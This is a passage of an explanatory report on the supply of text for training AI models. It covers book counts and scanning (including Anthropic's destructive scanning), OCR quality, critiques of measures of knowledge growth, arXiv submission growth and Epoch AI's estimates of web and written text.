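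*Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010) describes how Google counted books when it was planning to scan them all. Google collected almost a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries and other sources. Removing duplicates within each source left about 600 million, and grouping records that described the same book left 210 million. After excluding maps, recordings and other items, Google had 146 million printed and bound volumes. About 16 million were periodicals and government documents, which left 129,864,880 books.

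Google counted every edition of *Hamlet* separately, and the hardcover and paperback of the same text as two books, so its count is higher than the number of distinct texts. HathiTrust, a shared digital library run by research institutions, has listed 17.6 million volumes but 8.5 million book titles, though multi-volume works and periodicals explain part of the difference.

HowStuffWorks' *How Many Books Are There in the World?* cites a UNESCO estimate of 2.2 million new titles a year. At that pace, Google's 2010 count would have reached about 165 million by 2026, not counting e-books and many self-published works.

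The best large sample for the length of a book is the set of Harvard Library volumes that Google scanned. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) found that these volumes average 230,783 tokens. Excluding about 71,000 volumes with little or no text raises the average to about 247,000 tokens, or close to 200,000 words. The count also depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Tokenizers from five language models gave totals between 248 and 311 billion tokens for the same collection.

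Harvard's volumes are mostly old and thick, so the low estimate below assumes 100,000 words per book, or 125,000 tokens. The share scanned is based on Penn Libraries' figure of more than 40 million volumes digitised by Google and its partner libraries since 2004.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 130 million | 165 million |
| Tokens per book | 125,000 | 247,000 |
| Tokens in all books | 16 trillion | 41 trillion |
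| Tokens in 40 million scanned volumes | 5 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens in the rest | 11 trillion | 31 trillion |

If half the books repeat the text of others, all of these totals would be half as large. The last row also overstates how much text exists only on paper, because other organisations have scanned books and publishers have digital files of most recent titles.

As plain text, all the world's books would take up about 80 to 190 terabytes. That is less than a millionth of the world's storage capacity in 2007, so scanning every remaining book would not visibly change the share of information that is digitised. The scans could still add trillions of tokens of edited prose.

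Newspapers, periodicals and archives would add more. If they matched Harvard's average length, the 16 million bound periodicals and government documents that Google left out would contain about 4 trillion tokens. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) collected hundreds of billions of tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions as well as books. They preliminarily estimate that they could expand the collection to well over a trillion. Unpublished papers are much harder to estimate because archivists often catalogue letters and office files by the box, so there is no list of items to count.

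### Scanning books for AI

Scanning a book doesn't automatically make its text available for training. Google began scanning Harvard's books in 2006, but Cargnelutti and colleagues didn't release the text as a training dataset until 2025. They published 983,004 volumes that they believe are out of copyright, containing 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. At least 60% of the whole collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and nearly a third has no usable date.

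*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) lists three language models already trained partly on the collection. One of them, TypewriterLM, was trained only on English text from before 1913, and 97.7% of its 54 billion training tokens came from Harvard's books.

HathiTrust has a much larger collection of 19 million volumes, or 2.4 to 4.7 trillion tokens at 125,000 to 247,000 tokens per volume. According to the California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Membership and Infrastructure*, people in the United States can read only about 38% of the collection in full, and people elsewhere about 24%, mostly because of copyright. NISO's *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a project to make the collection more useful for research with AI, but only for lawful, noncommercial purposes. The volumes are already scanned,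 but most developers can't train on the majority of them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bought printed books, tore off the bindings, scanned every page and stored the digital copies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic. It bought most of the books used and in bulk, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Judge William Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use because the digital copies replaced the printed ones, as ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* explains.

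Court papers unsealed in January 2026 include an internal document in which Anthropic called the project "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" (Price, 2026, *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, quoting The Washington Post). Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, according to the part of the Post's article reproduced in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*. That suggests a cost of very roughly ten dollars a book. Each million books would supply between 0.12 and 0.25 trillion tokens.

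The Authors Guild notes that Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Those books were already digital, so downloading them gave one company more text without adding to what the world had digitised. Anthropic also bought and scanned some of the same books.

Even at ten dollars a book, nobody could scan everything by cutting it up. Destroying a used paperback is harmless if thousands of copies survive, but Taycher points out that some works, such as an obscure thesis in a university library, exist in only one or two copies. Libraries have to scan those without destroying them, and are still doing so in fairly small batches. Penn Libraries plans to add 350,000 items that no other library in Google's project can supply, and expects them to be available by autumn 2028. The University of Delaware Library (2026) is contributing more than 100,000 unique volumes.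 At Harvard's average length, the two batches would total about 0.1 trillion tokens.

### Errors in scanned text

A scan is a picture of a page, so optical character recognition (OCR) software has to convert it to text before a language model can train on it. The software makes mistakes, especially with old type, stained paper and complicated layouts. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which OCR turned "emerald green" into "e^merald ^reen" and garbled other passages much more.

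To measure the damage, they trained models on OCR versions of texts from before 1931 and on human transcriptions of the same texts. For the same amount of computing, the models trained on OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the OCR text with simple search-and-replace rules raised that to about 70%. A trillion scanned tokens are therefore less useful to a developer than a trillion tokens of clean text, although these percentages don't measure what share of the words in a scan is usable.

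Harvard's collection has similar problems, although Cargnelutti and colleagues found that OCR software generally read individual words satisfactorily. Their own software sorted 18 billion lines of text by type and labelled 13% of them as noise or broken text. It was right only 71% of the time in tests, so the 13% is approximate. OCR software did worst on tables, maps and sheet music, because it often reads the words correctly but loses their arrangement on the page.

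Lowry-Duda and colleagues later cleaned the collection further by removing almost two million pages that had been scanned or printed twice, deleting page numbers and running headers, and rejoining words split by hyphens. This left 217 billion tokens, 10% fewer than before. They also found that about 5% of paragraphs repeat another paragraph in the collection. The most common was a notice warning borrowers of a fine of five cents a day, which appeared 21,056 times in one version and 19,072 times in another. The next most common was a row of "Do. Do. Do.", the abbreviation for "ditto" in old tables.

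They scored each paragraph by how many bits per byte a small language model needed to predict it. The most predictable paragraph is "General Electric Company" repeated many times, from a column in a patent index. The least predictable paragraphs are mostly garbled OCR text. The team recommends against removing everything above a single cutoff, because mathematics and rare languages can also score high.

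Better OCR could recover more text from existing scans. Levine and colleagues note that newer systems, which use AI models to read images, are more accurate than older ones but sometimes insert modern facts into old documents. They are developing their own system to avoid this.

Even perfect transcription would leave old books different from modern text. Levine and colleagues trained two identically designed models with the same amount of computing, one on text from before 1931 and one on the modern web. The model trained on older text scored lower on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that OCR errors and the different mix of subjects account for the rest of the gap.

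### A one-off gain

Scanning all the remaining books would multiply the number of scanned volumes by 3.3 to 4.1. Google and its partners have scanned about 1.8 million volumes a year on average since 2004. At that pace, the remaining 90 to 125 million would take 50 to 70 years, though Anthropic's project suggests that a company willing to destroy the books could scan them much faster. Developers without access to Google's scans could expand their collections more than fourfold, but much of that growth would come from libraries and publishers sharing existing files.

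Each January, another year of old publications enters the public domain in the United States, which lets developers use books that libraries may have scanned long ago. New books, at 2.2 million titles a year, add between 0.3 and 0.5 trillion tokens annually, which is growth of less than 2% a year. That growth is linear if the number of titles stays constant. Publishers already produce new books as digital files, so there is no backlog of them to convert. Scanning the old books gives a fourfold gain, or two doublings, and after that the supply of text from books can grow only as fast as people write them.

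## Whether new knowledge grows as fast as the volume of documents

IDC counts only a tenth of the world's data as original content, though Larini gives no method for telling originals from copies. A tenth of the 218 zettabytes for 2025 is still about 22 zettabytes, or 2.7 terabytes per person.

A single percentage can't show whether original data grows more slowly than copies. If original data stays at a tenth of the total, it will grow as fast as the total and reach 54 zettabytes in 2029 under IDC's forecast. If it stays at 22 zettabytes a year, its share will fall to 4% by then. Original data can also contain no new knowledge, such as a security camera's overnight footage of an empty car park.

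Scientific papers are a better place to look for new knowledge, because journals try to publish only new results and databases record which papers build on which.

### Exponential papers and a linear knowledge index

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described the growth of science as exponential. For example, the number of scientific journals founded had risen about tenfold every 50 years since the mid-eighteenth century, or doubled about every 15 years. He expected growth to level off eventually, following a logistic curve, because otherwise scientists would one day outnumber people.

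Growth in the number of scientific papers has not slowed yet. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, cites estimates that the number of new papers grows by 5% to 9% a year. Fu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount*, counted 13 million papers in existence in 1970, 61 million in 2000 and 198 million in 2020. The total grew by 5.3% a year from 1970 to 2000 and by 6.1% a year from 2000 to 2020.

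The strongest case that knowledge grew more slowly comes from the same research group. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, with 1.76 billion citations among them, and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. For each year from 1920 they built the network of all papers published so far, in which every citation is a link. From each network they calculated a knowledge index, K:

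K = H¹ − Hᵀ

H¹ is the network's Shannon entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to identify a paper without using the links between papers. Hᵀ is its structural entropy, the number of bits needed when papers that build on the same earlier work share part of their code, as houses in one district share part of a postcode. In a small example from Fu and colleagues, four items take 2 bits each without structure and 1.5 on average with it, so the index is the difference, 0.5 bits. The index is based on the idea that knowledge is organised information, and it measures how many bits the organisation saves.

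To calculate the index, the researchers add up a contribution from each paper, p:

K(p) = −Σ [V(p) / (d·W)] · log₂[V(p) / (d·V(q))]

The sum runs over the d papers q that p cites, and W is the total number of citations in the network. V(p) is the number of citations p has received plus a share of the V of each paper that cites it. A paper with ten references adds a tenth of its V to the V of each one.

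Suppose papers B and C each cite only paper A, two newer papers cite only B, and two others cite only C. There are seven papers and six citations. V is 2 for B, 2 for C, and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for A. B and C each contribute −(2/6)·log₂(2/6) = 0.53 bits, for a total of 1.06 bits. The four newest papers contribute nothing because nobody has cited them yet. A contributes nothing because every chain of citations leads back to it, so knowing that a chain leads to A conveys no information.

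Kang and colleagues found that the number of publications rose exponentially while the index rose almost in a straight line. They fitted both a line and an exponential curve to the first 70% of each series and extended them over the remaining 30%. The line matched the index better for both papers and patents. The index also rose linearly within individual disciplines, though at different rates. The average new paper therefore adds less and less to the index. Contributions are very uneven, with 9% of publications accounting for 91% of the index.

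### How much of the straight line comes from the formula

Entropy grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of items. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely papers takes about 10 bits, and one of 2,000 takes about 11. If the number of papers doubles every 12 years, this entropy rises linearly, by one bit every 12 years. The index is a difference between two entropies, so it might rise linearly for the same reason.

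The seven-paper example shows that it can. If the pattern continues, two new papers cite each paper of the previous generation and nothing else. For this imaginary literature, the formula gives the following results.

| Generations after paper A | Papers | Index (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 63 | 3.77 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 8.64 |
| 15 | 65,535 | 13.64 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 18.64 |

The number of papers roughly doubles each generation, and after the first few generations the index rises by one bit each time. The index would grow linearly whatever the papers contained, even if they were all copies of A with a different reference at the end.

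The imaginary literature also reproduces the unequal distribution. After 20 generations, 11% of its papers account for 89% of the index, close to the 9% and 91% that Kang and colleagues found. Every paper except A has one reference, and every paper gets two citations in the next generation, so the papers with high scores are just the older ones, which have had time to collect descendants.

Real papers cite more than one earlier work, and some are cited far more often than others. Fu and colleagues allowed for this with the Barabási–Albert model, a standard model of growing networks. In this model, each new paper cites m existing papers and is more likely to cite those that already have many citations. They derived that the index grows approximately as the size of the network to the power 1/(m + 1). They take m to be around 10, so the power is about 1/11. The table applies both this rule and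 the logarithm to their counts of real papers.

| | Papers (millions) | log₂ of papers | Papers to the power 1/11 (1970 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 13 | 23.6 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 61 | 25.9 | 1.15 |
| 2020 | 198 | 27.6 | 1.28 |
| Straight line from 1970 to 2020, at 2000 | 124 | 26.0 | 1.17 |

A straight line between 1970 and 2020 fits the other two columns almost exactly, but for the number of papers it is off by a factor of two in 2000. Under the 1/11 rule, exponential growth in papers makes the index grow exponentially too, but 6% annual growth in papers becomes about 0.5% in the index, which is hard to distinguish from linear growth over 50 years. The model includes only papers that cite other papers at random, with a preference for popular ones, so it doesn't represent ideas or discoveries.

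So the formula can fully explain why the line is straight, but it can't by itself explain the slope, which differs between fields in ways the number of papers doesn't explain. Fu and colleagues found that biology had the highest index, although medicine had the most papers. They interpret this as a sign that biology has developed further. But their data contain 13.7 citations per paper within biology and 6.9 within medicine, so biologists' citing habits may explain the difference.

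Patents are a partial check, because they grew more slowly in number than papers did and their index still grew linearly. But the logarithm of a slower exponential also rises linearly, with a smaller slope.

The researchers defend the index mainly by arguing that it picks out important work. Fu and colleagues report that it identifies Nobel and Turing Award winners better than the h-index, a common measure based on how many well-cited papers a scientist has, and that it finds valuable papers with few citations. Kang and colleagues add that earlier work linked the index to the impact of classic papers. This is good evidence that papers with higher scores matter more than others in the same network. It doesn't show that the totals for 1970 and 2020 can be compared, because a measure can rank papers perfectly even if its total follows the logarithm of their number.

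One could also argue that knowledge grows logarithmically with the size of the literature, because doubling the literature with papers that build on existing ones adds only a fixed amount. If so, the index would be right, but the linear growth would still be an assumption in the formula rather than a finding from the data.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index is new, is not widely accepted and does not account for what papers mean. The index rises when thousands of papers cite a false result, but not when a correct result is published and nobody notices it.

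### Breaks in the line

The index grows linearly only in stretches. In most fields, Kang and colleagues found abrupt changes of slope, which they call inflection points. Computer science has one (around 1966), physics has three (around 1954, 1976 and 2004), and archaeology has six.

They suggest that breakthroughs cause these changes and test the idea with a measure of disruption called the CD index:

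CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is 0.4. A high score means the paper has largely replaced what came before. Inflection points were more common when a field's most disruptive paper of the year had a high score.

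The number of papers showed no unusual change around these points, so the index must respond to something else, perhaps breakthroughs or longer reference lists. Fu and colleagues had attributed sudden accelerations in the index to the average number of references passing a threshold, an explanation that requires no change in the quality of the work.

Kang and colleagues argue that people mistake these changes of slope for exponential growth, but people could also mistake exponential growth for a series of linear segments. Archaeology's six breaks divide a century into seven straight segments. Over that period, seven segments, each steeper than the last, can match steady growth of 5% a year to within about 6%. Calling growth linear therefore means less as the model allows more breaks.

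The tests of fit have weaknesses too. In the earlier study, a straight line fitted the index with an R² of at least 0.95 in 87% of 311 fields, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a straight line also fits exponential growth of 3% a year over 50 years with an R² of about 0.96, even though the quantity more than quadruples. The later study used a better test, comparing straight lines directly with exponential curves. However, it fitted the exponential curves to the logarithms of the data and then judged them on the original scale, which puts them at some disadvantage.

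### Sixty-one conjectures

Because the index is open to dispute, Kang and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on it. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, using a Wikipedia list and expert advice, and counted the years between each conjecture and its proof. The times in their table range from two years, for the art gallery problem, to 387 years, for the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. They averaged the times for each year of proof and found no significant trend, which they take as a sign that knowledge grows at a steady pace.

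Waiting time is a poor measure of that pace. If mathematicians proved twice as many conjectures each decade as in the one before, and the average wait stayed at 50 years, the number of proofs would grow exponentially but waiting times would show no trend. The sample also leaves out conjectures that are still open, whose waits are still getting longer.

The same table supports linear growth better if we count proofs instead. It lists 2 from the 1960s, 10 from each of the next three decades, 19 from the 2000s, 9 from the 2010s and 1 from 2021. Apart from the burst in the 2000s, the rate is close to constant, even though the number of mathematics papers rose steeply over the same period. However, the table includes only famous conjectures, and conjectures usually become famous by resisting proof for a long time, so it may miss many recent ones that mathematicians posed and proved quickly.

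### Heaps' law and first-rate results

Another way to look for novelty is to count distinct words. A longer text contains more of them, but the number doesn't grow in proportion, because most words in any new passage have already appeared. Heaps' law, named after the information scientist Harold Stanley Heaps, describes the pattern:

V = K·n^β

V is the number of distinct words in a text of n words, and K and β are constants fitted to the text (this K is unrelated to the knowledge index). For English, β is typically around 0.5. With K = 40 and β = 0.5, the law gives these figures.

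| Length of text (words) | Distinct words | New words per 1,000 words added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40,000 | 20 |
| 100 million | 400,000 | 2 |
| 10 billion | 4 million | 0.2 |

The longest text is 10,000 times as long as the shortest but has only 100 times as many distinct words. Many of the words that first appear late in a text would be names, misspellings and numbers, so the vocabulary that carries new ideas grows even less than this. New words also become rarer even when writers are as inventive as ever, because earlier text has already used so many. A fall in novelty per page is therefore weak evidence that people are running out of ideas.

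Under Heaps' law, if the total text grows exponentially, the number of distinct words grows more slowly, but still exponentially rather than linearly. If the text grows by 5% a year and β is 0.5, the number of distinct words grows by about 2.5% a year. The text then doubles in about 14 years, and the number of distinct words in about 28.

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate results grows with the logarithm of the total number of results, so it grows linearly when the total grows exponentially. For results that are important but not first-rate, he used fractional powers of the total, such as the square root. The table applies both rules to a literature that grows tenfold every 50 years, the rate de Solla Price gave for journals. The last column is in arbitrary units.

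| Year | All results | Square root | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1,000 | 6 |
| 50 | 10 million | 3,162 | 7 |
| 100 | 100 million | 10,000 | 8 |
| 150 | 1 billion | 31,623 | 9 |

The square root still grows exponentially, at a little over 2% a year, while the logarithm grows linearly, gaining a fixed amount every 50 years. So on Rescher's account, whether knowledge grows exponentially or linearly depends on how good a result must be to count.

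It is hard to decide which discoveries are first-rate without also fixing how fast their number grows. Someone who picks the ten greatest discoveries of each decade will find that the total grows linearly. Counting prize-winning discoveries has the same problem. The Nobel committees give a set number of science prizes a year, so the count would grow at about the same pace however fast science advanced.

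### Distinct concepts in the titles of papers

Milojević counted concepts in the titles of 20 million papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine instead of judging quality. The method splits each title into phrases at punctuation marks and at general words such as "study" or "using", and keeps at most the last three words of a phrase. For example, "High resolution energy filtered scanning tunneling microscopy" becomes "scanning tunneling microscopy".

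Years with more papers tend to have more distinct phrases simply because there is more text, as Heaps' law describes. Milojević therefore counted the distinct phrases in samples of exactly 10,000 title phrases, each drawn from about 3,000 papers. A higher count means the sample covers a wider range of ideas. The method is sensitive enough that an odd jump in astronomy in 1963 led Milojević to 46 medical papers from The Lancet that a database had filed under The Astrophysical Journal.

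The number of papers published each year doubled about every 16 years in physics, 12 in astronomy and 19 in biomedicine. Over the whole period, publication volume grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of distinct phrases per sample grew only a few-fold, and roughly linearly. The range of topics did not always follow the number of papers. American physics journals published only a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, but their range of topics did not shrink. Physics broadened fastest in a period that included the 1970s, when the number of papers stagnated.

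Papers by larger teams covered a narrower range of ideas. In physics and astronomy, samples of papers by teams of about 60 authors had 60% as many distinct phrases as the whole field, and physics papers with more than 100 authors had 35%. Adding large-team papers to a sample of single-author papers lowered the number of distinct phrases, so the large teams were not exploring a separate set of ideas.

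These comparisons within a field are convincing, but the contrast between a thousandfold and a few-fold rise is less so. A sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones. If an early sample has 3,000, the count can only slightly more than triple, even if the number of concepts in the whole field grows a thousandfold. Each sample also measures the variety of current work rather than a running total of concepts, so a field that added new concepts quickly and dropped old ones just as fast would show no growth.

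*Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) also objects that the method weights every phrase equally, although some are much more informative than others. It proposes a count that gives more weight to informative and fresh concepts. Milojević presents the number of concepts as a step towards measuring some of the more tangible aspects of knowledge, not as equal to the amount of knowledge.

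### Articles in Wikipedia

Encyclopedia editors try to have one article per subject, however many papers have appeared on it, so the number of articles is a running total of subjects covered. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (Zhang, 2022) uses monthly counts of English Wikipedia articles from 2001 to early 2022. Until 2006, the total grew roughly with the cube of time, as editors filled in obvious subjects and copied material from existing sources. After that, it grew slightly slower than linearly. Zhang's fitted curve gives 6.48 million articles for January 2022 and forecasts the following totals.

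| January | Forecast articles | Added over the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,729,834 | 254,199 | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 6,981,559 | 251,725 | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 7,230,982 | 249,423 | 3.6% |
| 2026 | 7,478,255 | 247,273 | 3.4% |

The yearly addition is nearly constant, so the percentage growth rate falls. Zhang's curve had matched the real counts to within 0.7% for most of the period after 2010, but the error grew from 0.5% in May 2021 to 0.8% in February 2022. The curve's later forecasts are therefore less reliable than its general shape.

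Wikipedia, which Zhang treats as a good stand-in for knowledge, may be a better measure of volunteers' time. The number of people who have edited it follows nearly the same curve as the number of articles, and edits per editor have stayed constant. If twice as many discoveries appeared each year, the same volunteers could not write twice as many articles. Wikipedia also limits which subjects can have an article, and adding a new discovery to an existing article doesn't change the count.

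The number of papers cited by Wikipedia's editors is a second measure, closer to Rescher's idea of selecting the best. By January 2022, the English edition cited about 1.85 million papers, less than 1% of the more than 250 million publications in the largest academic database Zhang used. The number of cited papers also grew nearly linearly. Here again, an editor has to read and cite each paper, typically about eight years after publication.

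Wikipedia's total length followed the same slightly slowing curve as its number of articles. For training AI models, the amount of text matters more directly than whether it contains new knowledge. A new algebra textbook may add nothing to mathematics and still give a model new explanations and exercises to learn from. Even if knowledge grows linearly, the supply of useful text could grow faster.

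### More papers from the same researchers

arXiv, an online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, shows how quickly the number of documents can now rise. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports its submissions for three Septembers. The growth rates are calculated from them.

| September | Submissions | Growth per year since the previous row |
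|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

The number doubled in eight years and then doubled again in two. Much of the recent rise came in 2026. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) gives 270,685 submissions for January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. Excluding September, the average was about 28,800 a month, and September was 40% above that.

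The number of scientists can't have doubled in two years, but submissions per author to archives like arXiv are rising sharply, according to Boboris. AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. Before these tools, one person could produce only so many independent papers, and moderators could spot anyone who submitted far more.

Some of the additional papers add little new knowledge. The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news site, reports that moderators increasingly see "thin" papers on narrow topics, dense text written by AI, and single studies split into several papers. Splitting a study increases the number of papers without adding results. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years.

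These reports come from moderators' experience, and nobody has yet measured how much knowledge the new papers contain. Moderators spend most of their time on doubtful submissions, so they may judge the new papers as a whole too harshly. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers. If so, many of the other new papers may come from researchers who finish their work faster with AI.

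On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap. It still received about 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Each paper counts only toward the uploader's limit, so a team of five can still submit ten papers a month.

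## How much public text people have written

Text differs from storage because someone has to write it. The amount people write in a year is the number of writers times the average number of words each one writes. Both numbers are limited, because there can't be more writers than people and nobody can write for more than 24 hours a day.

Few people write nearly as much as they have time to. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has twice estimated how much text exists. The earlier estimate, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), assumed that the average internet user writes between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year. Five ten-word text messages a day add up to about 18,000 words a year, and even 100,000 would take only about seven minutes a day at 40 words a minute. Habit limits most people's output more than time does, so they could write more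 if their habits changed.

One change is that people now type some of what they used to say aloud. The 2022 paper cites a study in which people spoke about 16,000 words a day, or nearly six million a year, almost all of them unrecorded. Hilbert and López cite a survey in which people reported spending less time face to face since they went online. When a conversation moves to a messaging app, it leaves text behind. Like the switch from paper to digital, this shift can raise the total only until most conversation has moved to text.

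### A model of writers and words

If five billion people each wrote 30,000 words a year, they would add 150 trillion words every year, and the stock would grow linearly. But the number of people online has risen steeply since 1990. The model below uses the S-shaped curve that Villalobos and colleagues fitted to internet use, which passes 50% of the population in 2016. To keep the arithmetic simple, it fixes the population at 8 billion and output at 30,000 words per writer. The number of writers in year t is

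N(t) = 8 billion / (1 + e^(−0.15·(t − 2016)))

and adding up everything they have written gives the stock:

S(t) = 30,000 · (8 billion / 0.15) · ln(1 + e^(0.15·(t − 2016)))

| Year | Writers (billions) | Words added per year (trillions) | Stock (trillions of words) | Yearly addition as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.16 | 5 | 32 | 15% |
| 2000 | 0.67 | 20 | 139 | 14% |
| 2010 | 2.3 | 69 | 546 | 13% |
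| 2020 | 5.2 | 155 | 1,660 | 9% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 214 | 3,545 | 6% |
| 2040 | 7.8 | 234 | 5,803 | 4% |
| 2050 | 8.0 | 239 | 8,170 | 3% |

In the twenty years to 2010, the growth rate barely changes, so growth looks exponential. If it continued at 13% a year, the stock in 2050 would be about nine times the figure in the table. In the later rows, nearly everyone is online and the yearly addition hardly changes, so the stock grows almost linearly. It keeps growing after the number of writers levels off because those writers keep writing.

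### Books and newsprint

Print shows how writing grew before most people were online. A 2011 Wall Street Journal column, based on the inventory of storage capacity, reported that the data stored in books roughly doubled between 1986 and 2007, while newsprint rose 91% and the world's population grew by about a third. To double in 21 years, book data had to grow 3.4% a year, or about 2% a year per person. Total storage capacity grew 119-fold over the same period.

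The figures in eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes* imply that the inventory's total for paper grew by a factor of 2.2, which fits the column's claim. Newsprint grew by less, so either books slightly more than doubled or other print, such as advertising, grew faster than both. The inventory measures the capacity of printed copies, so a second print run of a bestseller adds as much to the total as a new book of the same length.

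Lyman and Varian counted original content instead, and their rough growth rates for around 1999 are lower still. They estimated 2% annual growth in new books, periodicals and office documents, and a 2% annual decline in newspapers.

Counting bytes understates how much of people's reading still came from print. Bialik's *The World's Information Explosion* (2011), a blog post that accompanied the column, describes a study of American media use in 2008. Older media such as books and newspapers made up a trivial share of the bytes people consumed but a respectable minority of the words.

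### Five estimates from 2022

The 2022 paper estimated the stock of text in five ways. The ranges are 90% intervals, meaning the researchers thought the true value had a 90% chance of falling inside if the model's assumptions hold.

| Method | Stock (trillions of words) | 90% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 96 | 45–284 | 17% |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 52–6,530 | not estimated |
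| Popular platforms | 441 | 121–1,460 | 8% |
| Internet users | 2,010 | 647–6,280 | 8% |
| Recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100–428,000 | 5% |
| All five combined | 741 | 69–71,300 | 7% |

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that is often used as a source of training text. Each of its monthly crawls contained 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text, and about half the web addresses were new.

The researchers estimated the amount of text on indexed websites by multiplying the tens of billions of sites in search engines by 500 to 50,000 words per site. For popular platforms, they added up a year of YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts, and assumed these make up 5% to 40% of the internet.

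The method based on internet users is the writers-times-words model, but it uses United Nations population projections instead of a fixed 8 billion people. The simplified version above gives 1,986 trillion words for 2022, almost the same as the paper's 2,010 trillion. The match isn't independent evidence for the estimate, because both figures use the same guess about how much each person writes.

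The highest estimate, for recorded speech, counts the words that pass through a digital device in phone calls, text messages or video meetings. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that these make up between 0.5% and 50% of everything people say and write. They trust this estimate and the one from the internet-user model least. They interpret the combined range of estimates as showing how much text could be collected with increasing effort. A single rich company such as Google could very likely get about 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a years-long worldwide project to record all text messages, phone calls and video meetings, which they consider far outside what the public would now accept.

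In the combined model, the stock's growth slows from 7% a year to 1% by 2100. Linear growth produces this kind of decline in percentage terms. If people add the same amount every year from 2016 on, then by 2100 each year's addition will be about 1/84 of the stock, or 1.2%.

The researchers tested the shape of their curve on monthly submissions to the discussion site Reddit. An exponential curve missed the slowdown in recent years, and an S-curve flattened too much. The product of the two fitted better than either. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both simpler curves are special cases of the combined one, which therefore could not have fitted worse.

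Professional writing might not grow with the number of people online. For scientists, authors and open-source programmers, the 2022 paper assumed output would grow with the world economy, at 4% to 5% a year. That is exponential growth, doubling about every 16 years, and the number of scientific papers has grown at least that fast. But economies grow partly because each worker produces more valuable things, and a book can become more valuable without getting longer. Over many decades, population size also limits the number of professionals.

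### Counting the indexed web

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimates and switched from words to tokens, with each token equal to about 0.8 English words.

| Source | Stock (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Whole web | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to text | 300 |
| Video, converted to text | 1,350 |

The indexed web is the set of pages that search engines list. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from search results, using van den Bosch and colleagues' method. They measured the share of pages containing a given word in RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for that word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index must hold about 250 billion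 pages.

They repeated this with 100 words, ranging from common to rare. The median estimate for Google's index was 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl has 75 billion distinct addresses, so it has copied perhaps a third of that index.

Some of the uncertainty comes from Google, whose interface for programmers gave counts about twice those on its ordinary results page. The researchers used the higher counts. The estimate also depends on how much of the web is in English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are, but another organisation puts English at only 20% of web content. If the lower share is right, the web could be 2.25 times as large as the estimate. Changes in how often people use particular words made less than 10% difference.

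Converting a page count into a token count requires an average page length. The published totals imply about 2,000 tokens per page for the indexed web and 1,700 for Common Crawl, but a sample of 1,000 RefinedWeb pages averaged about 640. RefinedWeb's pages had already been cleaned and filtered, which may explain much of the difference. At 640 tokens per page, 250 billion pages would hold 160 trillion tokens instead of 510 trillion.

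### Why the index has not grown

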